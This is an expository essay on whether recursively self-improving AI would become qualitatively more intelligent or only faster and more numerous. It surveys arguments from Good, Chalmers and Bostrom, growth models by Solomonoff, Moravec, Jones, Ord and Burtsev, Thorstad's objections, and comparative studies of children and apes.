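# Whether self-improving AI would become superintelligent or only faster

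## What counts as faster and what counts as more intelligent

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) helps build a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. Writers disagree about how far this process would go and what it would produce. It might produce machines that solve problems no human mind could solve. Or it might produce human-level thinking that runs faster and in more copies, which could change the world a great deal without achieving anything that people couldn't achieve themselves with enough time.

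The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI roughly as capable as a typical person at most intellectual tasks. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses both terms in much this way and sets a concrete bar for superintelligence. Such a system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, while taking perhaps a tenth of the time. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are.

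### Good's argument

In the report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that once a good enough machine exists, people can use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. Later writers quote the version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge (1993) quotes this proviso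 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the year 2000.

The argument starts from a machine that already far surpasses everyone, so it gives no reason to think that a machine only as capable as a typical person would get that far. It also doesn't establish how large the later improvements would be. Even if greater intelligence always brings greater skill at design, so that each machine can build a better one, the improvements could shrink with each generation.

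### Chalmers's version and its weak point

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument from three premises so that a critic could see which step to attack. The first is that there will be AI of at least human level. The second is that if such AI exists, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The third is that if that AI exists, there will soon be superintelligence, which he defined as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

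The second premise takes an AGI past the human level. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend. For example, developers who reach the human level by machine learning can then improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer, may not be a method they can extend, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a person's brain does not yield a cleverer person.

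Chalmers's third premise depends on what the article calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If intelligence has a sensible numerical scale and every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But in Chalmers's own example of diminishing returns, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation still improves on its predecessor, though none is more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first designer.

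Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he still found the thesis plausible. His evidence is that small differences in design ability among humans seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, contributed to the computer, while an average person would have contributed nothing important. This seems weak support for the thesis, because it shows that a somewhat better designer can make a much more important product, whereas the thesis requires the product to be a correspondingly better *designer*. Chalmers had firmer ground for doubting that humans are near the top of the scale, since it would be surprising if evolution had only recently run into an upper limit.

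The argument also does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that capacity and the others people care about. Chalmers treated the strength of this link as an open question. An AI could therefore become vastly better at writing AI software while its scientific judgement improved much less.

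Chalmers stipulates that a system that becomes faster, with no other relevant change, has not become more intelligent. An explosion in speed needs its own argument, and Chalmers quotes a short one that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Yudkowsky assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once human-level AIs do the designing, their first two years of work double their own speed, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The designers in this argument have the same ideas sooner, without becoming more intelligent.

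Intelligence could also increase without a gain in speed. Each generation might be 10 percent more intelligent than the last and still need ten calendar years to design its successor, so intelligence would rise slowly. An intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent, as Chalmers put it, although they would reinforce each other. He also noted that a modest rise in intelligence with a large rise in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. An observer who saw only the effects could mistake one for the other.

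### Speed, numbers and quality

The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge had drawn a similar line in 1993. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity", and supposed that "strong superhumanity" would be something more profound, though hard to describe. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, enormously sped up, would reach a single human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked a mailing list whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if someone sped it up enough. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied that speed raises only the number of problems a mind solves in a given period, not its ability to find good solutions, so a dog would still have a dog's mind even if it lived for millennia.

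Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* turned this into three forms.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage about a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times faster than a biological one. It would need only seconds to get through a book and a single afternoon to produce a doctoral thesis. At a million times the speed of a biological brain, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

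A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. People can improve it by adding members or by organising them better, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, and it does best on work that divides into parts. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* took a narrower view and excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

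A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom's analogy is the gap between humans and other animals.

There are three corresponding kinds of improvement. A speed gain lets a system do the same tasks in less time or with less computing. A collective gain lets a group of AIs do more because it has more members or is better organised. A quality gain lets a system do tasks that the earlier system could not do with any practical amount of extra time or number of copies. The reading-group guide compares these to a baker learning to bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

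Speeding up a mind usually makes it more capable than adding copies would. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a group gains only where the work splits into parallel parts, and that it has communication overhead that a single fast mind avoids. A person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A test that allows extra copies should therefore also allow extra time.

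Bostrom also argued that any of the three forms could eventually create the others, so all have the same "indirect reach" even though they are directly good at different things. If he is right, a gain in speed can also lead to a gain in quality, because a fast enough human-level mind would design a better one. But this assumes that human-level minds can design better minds, which Chalmers had to argue for.

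Calling an AI "superintelligent" does not specify whether it has become faster or more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A million copies of an expert-level AI, well organised and running at ten times human speed, might meet their standard even if no single copy had a thought that a human expert could not have. Chalmers's standard excludes speed, so it is much harder to meet this way.

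### Would more time have done it?

When a new system can do a task that the old one could not, the improvement counts as a gain in quality only if the old system would still have failed with more time, more copies or more memory. Otherwise, the improvement was in speed or in numbers.

If a mind became 1,000 times faster, a job that used to take it ten years would take 3.65 days. This would be an enormous gain for work that consists of a long series of manageable steps, such as translating a library.

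A faster computer barely helps with some problems. One example is deciding whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up exactly to a given target. The obvious method is to try every selection, and each number added to the list doubles how many there are. *2.4 Growth rates*, a chapter of a course text on data structures, shows that if a computer can handle 1,000 elements in an hour with a method whose work doubles in this way, a computer ten times faster can handle 1,003. Each thousandfold increase in speed, which is about ten doublings, adds only about ten more elements.

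A different method may do far better because it doesn't examine the selections one by one. It keeps a row of boxes, one for each possible total, and goes through the list once, marking the new totals that each number allows. With the numbers 3 and 5, the marked boxes are 0, 3, 5 and 8. If no number exceeds 1,000, a list of 60 numbers needs about 60,000 boxes, and 60 passes along the row take about 3.6 million steps.

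The table compares the two methods at a million steps per second. The times in its second column come from Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 textbook *Computers and Intractability*, as given on a University of Victoria page. The other figures are calculated.

| Numbers in the list | Try every selection | Try every selection, 1,000 times faster | Mark the reachable totals, at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
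| 30 | 17.9 minutes | 1 second | 0.9 seconds |
| 40 | 12.7 days | 18 minutes | 1.6 seconds |
| 50 | 35.7 years | 13 days | 2.5 seconds |
| 60 | 366 centuries | 37 years | 3.6 seconds |

The fast machine takes about as long with 60 numbers as the slow one takes with 50. Adding copies helps no more than adding speed, since a thousand slow machines that divide the selections among them take as long as the single fast one. With 100 numbers, a million slow machines would need about 40 billion years, while the better method would take ten seconds on one of them. Princeton's *6.6 Intractability* gives the more extreme example of finding the shortest route through 1,000 cities by trying every order. Even if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer that ran for the life of the universe, together they would try only a tiny fraction of the orders.

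Sometimes no better method exists, or people haven't found one. When the numbers in the list run to dozens of digits, the row of boxes becomes too long to be practical. For the general problem, computer scientists know only methods whose running time grows exponentially, according to a teaching example from UNSW in Sydney. On such a problem, a more intelligent system might do little better than a less intelligent one.

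### Where the line blurs

A system can use extra speed to find better answers. A chess program on a faster computer looks further ahead in the same three minutes and plays stronger moves, and an opponent could reasonably call it a better player. By the test this is a speed gain, because the old computer would have found the same moves with more time. The row for 50 numbers is harder to classify. One slow machine needs 35.7 years, which most people would call impractical, but a thousand of them need 13 days, which a large company could easily afford. The answer depends on how much time and how many copies count as practical, and there is no sharp boundary.

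Without the word "practical", the distinction might vanish. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, observed that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, a device able to carry out any computation, with enough scrap paper. A patient clerk could then work through a superintelligence's program by hand, and minds would differ only in speed. But someone would have to give the clerk the program, and more time to carry out programs might not enable the clerk to discover one. Hal Finney (1997), replying to Bostrom, argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long or hard they thought. Finney suggested giving ordinary people hard puzzles from Mensa tests and unlimited time, to see whether they eventually solved them.

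Someone who knows only how to try every selection might, after a week's thought, think of marking totals. That person would have needed only more time to find the better method, even though the table shows a large difference between the methods. The test therefore has to apply to the whole system, including its ability to find new methods, and its result is much harder to establish than a running time. The most direct evidence comes from giving the old system many more attempts and seeing whether it catches up.

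For any case of self-improvement, one can then ask what improved, whether more time or more copies would have done as well, and what stopped the improvement or would stop it. The last question is separate because a process can produce real gains in quality and still reach a plateau, where further rounds add little or nothing. Chalmers's shrinking series, for example, levels off after a rise of about 21 percent, however many generations follow.

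## Solomonoff's self-accelerating computer and the growth models that followed

Chalmers's shrinking series levels off because each gain is half as large as the one before. If the gains stay the same size and the time between them shrinks, the process can in theory reach infinity within a few years. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff built an early model of this kind, in which computers take over the work of making computing cheaper.

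The philosopher Toby Ord gives a simplified version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the AI strategy research group Forethought. As in Yudkowsky's 1996 argument, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, six months, three months and so on. These times add up to four years, after which speed has doubled infinitely many times.

Solomonoff's own equations are more gradual. They track the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability. The cost of computing halves every four years while humans alone do the research, and it falls faster in proportion to the community's size. People also spend a fixed sum on new machines every year. If that sum could buy a machine community as large as the human one at the starting price, the total size becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years with a tenth of the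 spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down as they approach it, but he still thought it very likely that the community could grow a hundredfold in about 11 years.

Both versions describe gains in speed or numbers, because the machines are only as good at research as people are.

### A minimum time for each round

In the simplified version, the first ten doublings take up all but the last 34 hours of the four years. The eleventh then takes 17 hours, and the twentieth takes two minutes. Rounds this short are impossible if they involve making chips or training a model. Generation time is the time a round takes to get from one system to its improved successor.

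If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four happen on the same dates as before. The fifth takes three months instead of six weeks and ends at year 4, when the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed is finite then and at every later date.

| Doublings so far | Speed compared with the start | Date with no minimum | Date with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
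| 1 | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| 3 | 8 times | Year 3.5 | Year 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 times | Year 3.75 | Year 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 times | Year 3.875 | Year 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 34 hours before year 4 | Year 5.25 |
| 20 | About a million times | 2 minutes before year 4 | Year 7.75 |

The minimum keeps the speed from becoming infinite, but it delays a millionfold gain by less than four years. After year 4, the speed still rises sixteenfold every year if each round yields a full doubling. That assumption is the more doubtful one, and the later models try to relax it.

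### How strong the feedback has to be

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec weakened the assumptions step by step to see when the infinity would disappear. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and that knowledge makes them more powerful. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, as when a better algorithm and a better circuit each double what a machine can do. The result is singular growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

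Moravec considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power rises with the square of knowledge and again reaches infinity in a finite time.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) located the boundary between exponential and singular growth more exactly. If a quantity grows at a rate equal to its size raised to the power 1, its growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Any higher power gives singular growth, in which the quantity becomes infinite at a finite, though possibly remote, date. From a starting size of 1, this happens at time 1 if the power is 2, and at time 100 if the power is 1.01. Moravec also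 found that growth can eventually overtake every exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example when the rate is roughly the size multiplied by its own logarithm.

Finney objected in 1999 that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort. The equation in most recent models has a term for each of these problems.

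### Deriving the modern model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how technology advances:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is their individual productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate or obstruct each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent β (beta), which is greater than 0, allows for ideas that become harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed research staff would raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds a constant amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of A.

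With a fixed number of researchers, the equation doesn't even produce exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology grew exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially too.

AI could supply the growing research staff itself. Let A now stand for the efficiency with which AI software uses computing, and suppose that AIs can do all the research as well as people can. If a software improvement halves the computing that each AI needs, the same chips can run twice as many AIs. The labour available is therefore the amount of computing, C, multiplied by efficiency, so L = C × A. This product is also called effective compute. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

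dA/dt = δ (C A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, everything before the final A is a constant. By Moravec's rule, growth is then singular if the exponent 1+λ−β is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard. Growth accelerates if the extra research outweighs the extra difficulty.

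If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 13 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinitely many that follow take another 6.7 years in total. If β is 0.8 instead, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. Efficiency still rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps declining, so an exponent below the threshold doesn't by itself create a plateau. When λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time.

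The letter r stands for two different quantities in the literature. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1+λ−β. Forethought's Tom Davidson uses it for the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, which in the model is λ/β. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and Davidson's is 1.5. Both rise above 1 when λ exceeds β, but other values are not comparable.

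### More researchers of the same quality

Ord points out that because A measures efficiency, the model describes a "labour explosion", in which the supply of human-level research work grows faster and faster, rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also put some of their effort into becoming more intelligent, and presumably would where that helped most. But the equation has no term for gains in intelligence, so it shows only gains in the AIs' speed and numbers.

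It also assumes that doubling the number of copies of an AI helps research as much as doubling the number of researchers. *Rebooting the singularity*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, makes this assumption by default. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that each human researcher brings different training and ideas, whereas copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate. He argued that the copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker candidates over time. The critic agreed that a couple of extra Avas would help about as much as expected, but thought that nobody in a company staffed entirely by Avas would notice the blind spots they all shared.

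If the critic is right, a large group of copies would have a low λ, and acceleration would be harder to achieve. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raises the related concern that research may not divide well among many simultaneous workers. Solomonoff expected the opposite from a single large machine, because its parts could share everything in full detail, while human scientists can share only what they put into words. He therefore expected that increasing the machine's capacity would increase its scientific output by a much larger factor, and he preferred "two experts in the same head" to two in the same room. This would correspond to a λ above 1, which Jones's equation excludes. A λ estimated from human laboratories therefore may not hold for AIs.

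### When repeated rounds can reach infinity

Jones's equation treats time as continuous, so every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but real self-improvement happens in rounds. Ord compares it to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, where the volume steps up about every tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to travel back. A continuous equation describes such short steps well enough, but a round of AI development can take months or years.

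Ord therefore gives each round its own generation time and gain, and proves that the total becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity. If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, even infinitely many rounds leave the system below some ceiling. Chalmers's shrinking series has such a ceiling, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a similar example in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016).

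Infinitely many generations fit into a finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough. Times of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years, but the sum of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit, even though these times also shrink towards zero.

Growth that fails the condition on generation times is not singular, however large the gains. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, and each round multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds, or 25 months, it has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite at a finite date. In a second example, the times shrink very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and round n adds only 1/n to A. After four rounds A has roughly tripled. This growth is singular, but A takes about a hundred years to become infinite. Proving that growth is or isn't singular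 is therefore very little help in predicting how much a system will improve in the next few years.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. If they can't, AI growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite in a finite time. Monthly growth rates that rose from 10 percent to 20 and then 30, for example, would not imply a coming singularity. No finite record of past growth could show whether one was coming, because the theorem concerns what happens over infinitely many rounds. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which can at least be measured.

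### What becomes infinite

Even a completed singularity need not mean unlimited intelligence. If engineers measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake, that figure becomes infinite when the AI stops making mistakes, though its reliability has only risen to 100 percent. Ord gives a similar warning about the evaluation group METR's "time horizon", which measures how long a task an AI can complete. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the same AI might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

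The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. A true singularity would still be visible on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, but a broader measure can hide it by including abilities that the growing quantity does not improve.

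More effective compute may not make an AI better at every kind of intellectual work. Much recent progress has come from training in which an evaluator can reliably recognise a correct answer. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed, even with unlimited computing, where nobody has a clear way to rate the results. If he is right, efficiency could reach infinity in the model while the AI remained worse than people at some intellectual work. This seems to be the growth models' most important limitation in judging whether AI would become more intelligent or only faster, and a larger exponent wouldn't remove it.

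### Four phases and a plateau

Ord's more realistic picture limits how short a round of improvement can be and how capable a system can become. At first humans do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AIs take over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate. Finally the gains from each round dwindle and capability levels off.

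The minimum time for a round of improvement depends on what is being improved. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades, better training for a model takes months, and a change to the software around a model may take seconds. Ord expects the fast rounds to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. For example, an AI that keeps rewriting the software around its model still has the same model.

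The phases follow from an assumption that every round raises A by a fixed percentage until the system nears its ceiling. Ord finds this plausible, but if the percentage shrank early, the third phase might be short or absent. The ceiling could come from the chips, the type of algorithm, the training data or flaws in the AI that began the process, so it might be well below the theoretical maximum of intelligence. The process could still be fast and harmful. If automation made research just ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would happen every year.

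### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that nobody has given good reason to expect growth to keep accelerating for long enough to produce that result. Growth often accelerates for a while and then slows. A well-known 1960 model projected that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

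One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, the figure was below one. Thorstad argues that replacing the researchers with AIs wouldn't change this, because the remaining problems are harder. Even a modest decline in research productivity would become very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

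Bottlenecks could also slow growth. If nine tenths of the time a process takes could be eliminated but the remaining tenth could not be reduced, the process could become at most ten times faster. Improving hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and one slow step could delay the rest. Physical limits on chips would slow growth further.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

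These points count against the arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom. Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his achievement doesn't show that better designers will keep producing proportionately better designs. Bostrom's 2014 book models an AI whose intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. The model assumes that progress gets easier as the AI gets more intelligent. Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he supposed a roughly constant effort had sustained. Thorstad replies that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up the pace only by using far more money and labour.

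### Replies to Thorstad

The modern growth model already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as β. Difficulty prevents acceleration only if it outweighs the extra research that each improvement makes possible. Thorstad's own example of chips illustrates this. Chip performance doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so research effort had to rise eighteen-fold to compensate, which is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of performance, which in the model is a λ/β of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Moore's law needed ever more researchers, but if every doubling of chip performance had automatically doubled their number, there would have been more than enough.

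This is an average over the past, so it can't show that the ratio will stay above 1. Thorstad's objection to local evidence applies to it as it does to Turing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for AI software and finds that it has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. However, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls the underlying data weak.

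*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors in which progress in each speeds up the others, and an economy whose rising output pays for more research. In this model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. This answers the claim that any single slow step must end the process, but only for steps that AI can eventually take over. If a step has a minimum duration, Ord's theorem rules out the singularity, though not a long period of very fast growth.

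The evidence that performance rises only linearly depends partly on the scale used to measure it, as the Elo example shows. This reply works well for chess and Go, where another natural scale gives exponential growth. It also raises a problem for believers in an intelligence explosion, because "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning either until someone defends a scale.

*Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Some of Forethought's forecasts are also more modest than the claim Thorstad attacks. Its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and predicts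 that it would eventually die down. Thorstad could accept such a burst and still deny that it would make AIs orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

The outcome may also depend on how much of the process AI takes over. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50 percent if AIs improve only software, 65 percent if they improve only chip technology, and 80 percent if they only expand chip production. These figures are judgements. Chip production has the highest figure, but presumably also some of the slowest rounds of improvement.

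### A model in which delay and difficulty decide

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these considerations in one model. Its central quantity resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of people whom each patient infects:

R = χa/σ

Here, a is the amount by which a gain in AI research ability could raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The share of that benefit that survives testing, training and integration into the next system is χ (chi), which lies between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later rounds if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1. This balance of feedback against difficulty resembles that of λ against β, except that R can change as the AI improves.

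In the basic model, adding chips or staff speeds up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own improvement. If an improvement takes six months to increase research ability, and R is 2, its effect can at most double every six months, however much research the laboratory does in the meantime. This delay limits growth in the same way as the three-month minimum in the simplified Solomonoff model.

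Burtsev then lets difficulty rise without limit as AI approaches a fixed frontier. In the scenarios below, AGI lies halfway to the frontier and superintelligence 80 percent of the way. Improvements take half a year to feed back. Burtsev chose the starting pace so that AGI would arrive in 24 years without help from AI. The highest values of R are calculated from the model's formula.

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
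|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak amplification | 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Passing the threshold causes no sudden change. Feedback that never reaches it still shortens the path from AGI to superintelligence by about 19 years, and feedback that barely passes it, well before AGI, shortens the path by 60 years. In every scenario R eventually falls below 1, because the model makes progress ever harder near the frontier. The plateau is therefore an assumption, and a new type of algorithm could move the frontier outwards and begin another period of amplification. Burtsev has no direct measurements of a, χ or σ and doesn't offer the dates as forecasts, but they show how strongly the outcome depends on these unknown values.

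The model also allows several laboratories to improve one another's work, in which case R can exceed 1 for the group even when it is below 1 for every member. In one scenario, three laboratories that share their advances get from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that are more secretive take 6.1 years, even though they put in more effort and have shorter delays.

Burtsev measures capability by the drop in resources needed to do a fixed set of tasks at a fixed standard of quality. This measure can register some gains in quality, such as when a better method cuts the time needed for a problem from centuries of computing to a few seconds. But it leaves out any task that the earlier system could not do however many resources it had, because there is no starting figure to compare. The 0.45 years in the last row is the time in which known tasks come to need far fewer resources,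 and the model cannot show whether the AI also learns to do anything that was previously impossible.

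## The human brain as a precedent, and whether anything lies above it

A growth model can't show whether an improved mind would do things that were previously impossible, but history contains one case, the evolution of the human brain from an ape's. Humans do mathematics, science and much else that no other ape can do. Bostrom used the gap between humans and other animals as his model for quality superintelligence.

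*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports that human brains are roughly three times as large as those of the great apes. The human and chimpanzee lineages split about six million years ago. Chimpanzees have had as long as humans since then and still have no mathematics. More time doesn't seem to make up for whatever changed in humans, so by that test the change was a gain in quality and not only in speed.

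It is less clear whether the larger brain made humans better at every kind of thinking or mainly better at learning from other people, with the rest of the gain coming from knowledge accumulated over many generations. If tripling the brain's size made humans better at solving problems of all kinds, a further increase in a machine might achieve as much again. But if the decisive step was the ability to build on what others know, an AI that has learned from humanity's books may already have taken it, and there may be no second step of the same kind.

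### Young children compared with apes

Herrmann and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not yet been to school. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centres in Africa and Indonesia and had grown up in close contact with humans. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two quantities was larger, and six were social, such as working out what someone was trying to do. If human brains are better all round, the children should have had a similar lead in both groups of tasks.

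| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' aims and gaze | 65% | 40% | 36% |

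The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and only 23 percent of them managed to fetch a reward with a stick, compared with 74 percent of the chimpanzees. The largest difference, in the children's favor, was in learning to solve a simple but not obvious problem by watching someone else do it first. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills make the rest of human thinking possible. They expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

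The results are good evidence that social learning develops early and strongly in humans. They are weaker evidence against a general improvement, because the children were two and a half years old and the chimpanzees were ten on average. A human brain is far from mature at two and a half, so a general advantage might appear only later. Testing older children would not settle this, because schooling would have affected their scores.

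The children also did better than the apes on three of the four causality tasks, the ones that did not involve handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, but they have not built a civilisation, so social skill cannot be enough by itself.

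### What brains did and what culture did

The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), gives more weight to culture. He argues that early humans could already think creatively, because copying a complex new skill requires guessing what each step is for. Yet their culture barely changed for hundreds of thousands of years. In a typical generation nobody benefited from any innovation, so the benefits of innovation can hardly have driven the evolution of the brain. Deutsch thinks the benefits of preserving knowledge drove it, and that early societies preserved knowledge by training children never to depart from tradition.

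How early societies treated new ideas is conjecture, and small populations may also have slowed progress. Deutsch doubts that population was ever the biggest factor, because ancient Athens achieved so much more than the rest of the world at the time. Whatever the cause, in the only known case of human-level intelligence, minds able to improve their own tools and methods went a very long time without improving them rapidly.

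If evolution selected brains for copying faithfully, as Deutsch argues, it never selected them for discovery, and someone who designs a mind for discovery might do much better than evolution did. Deutsch doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

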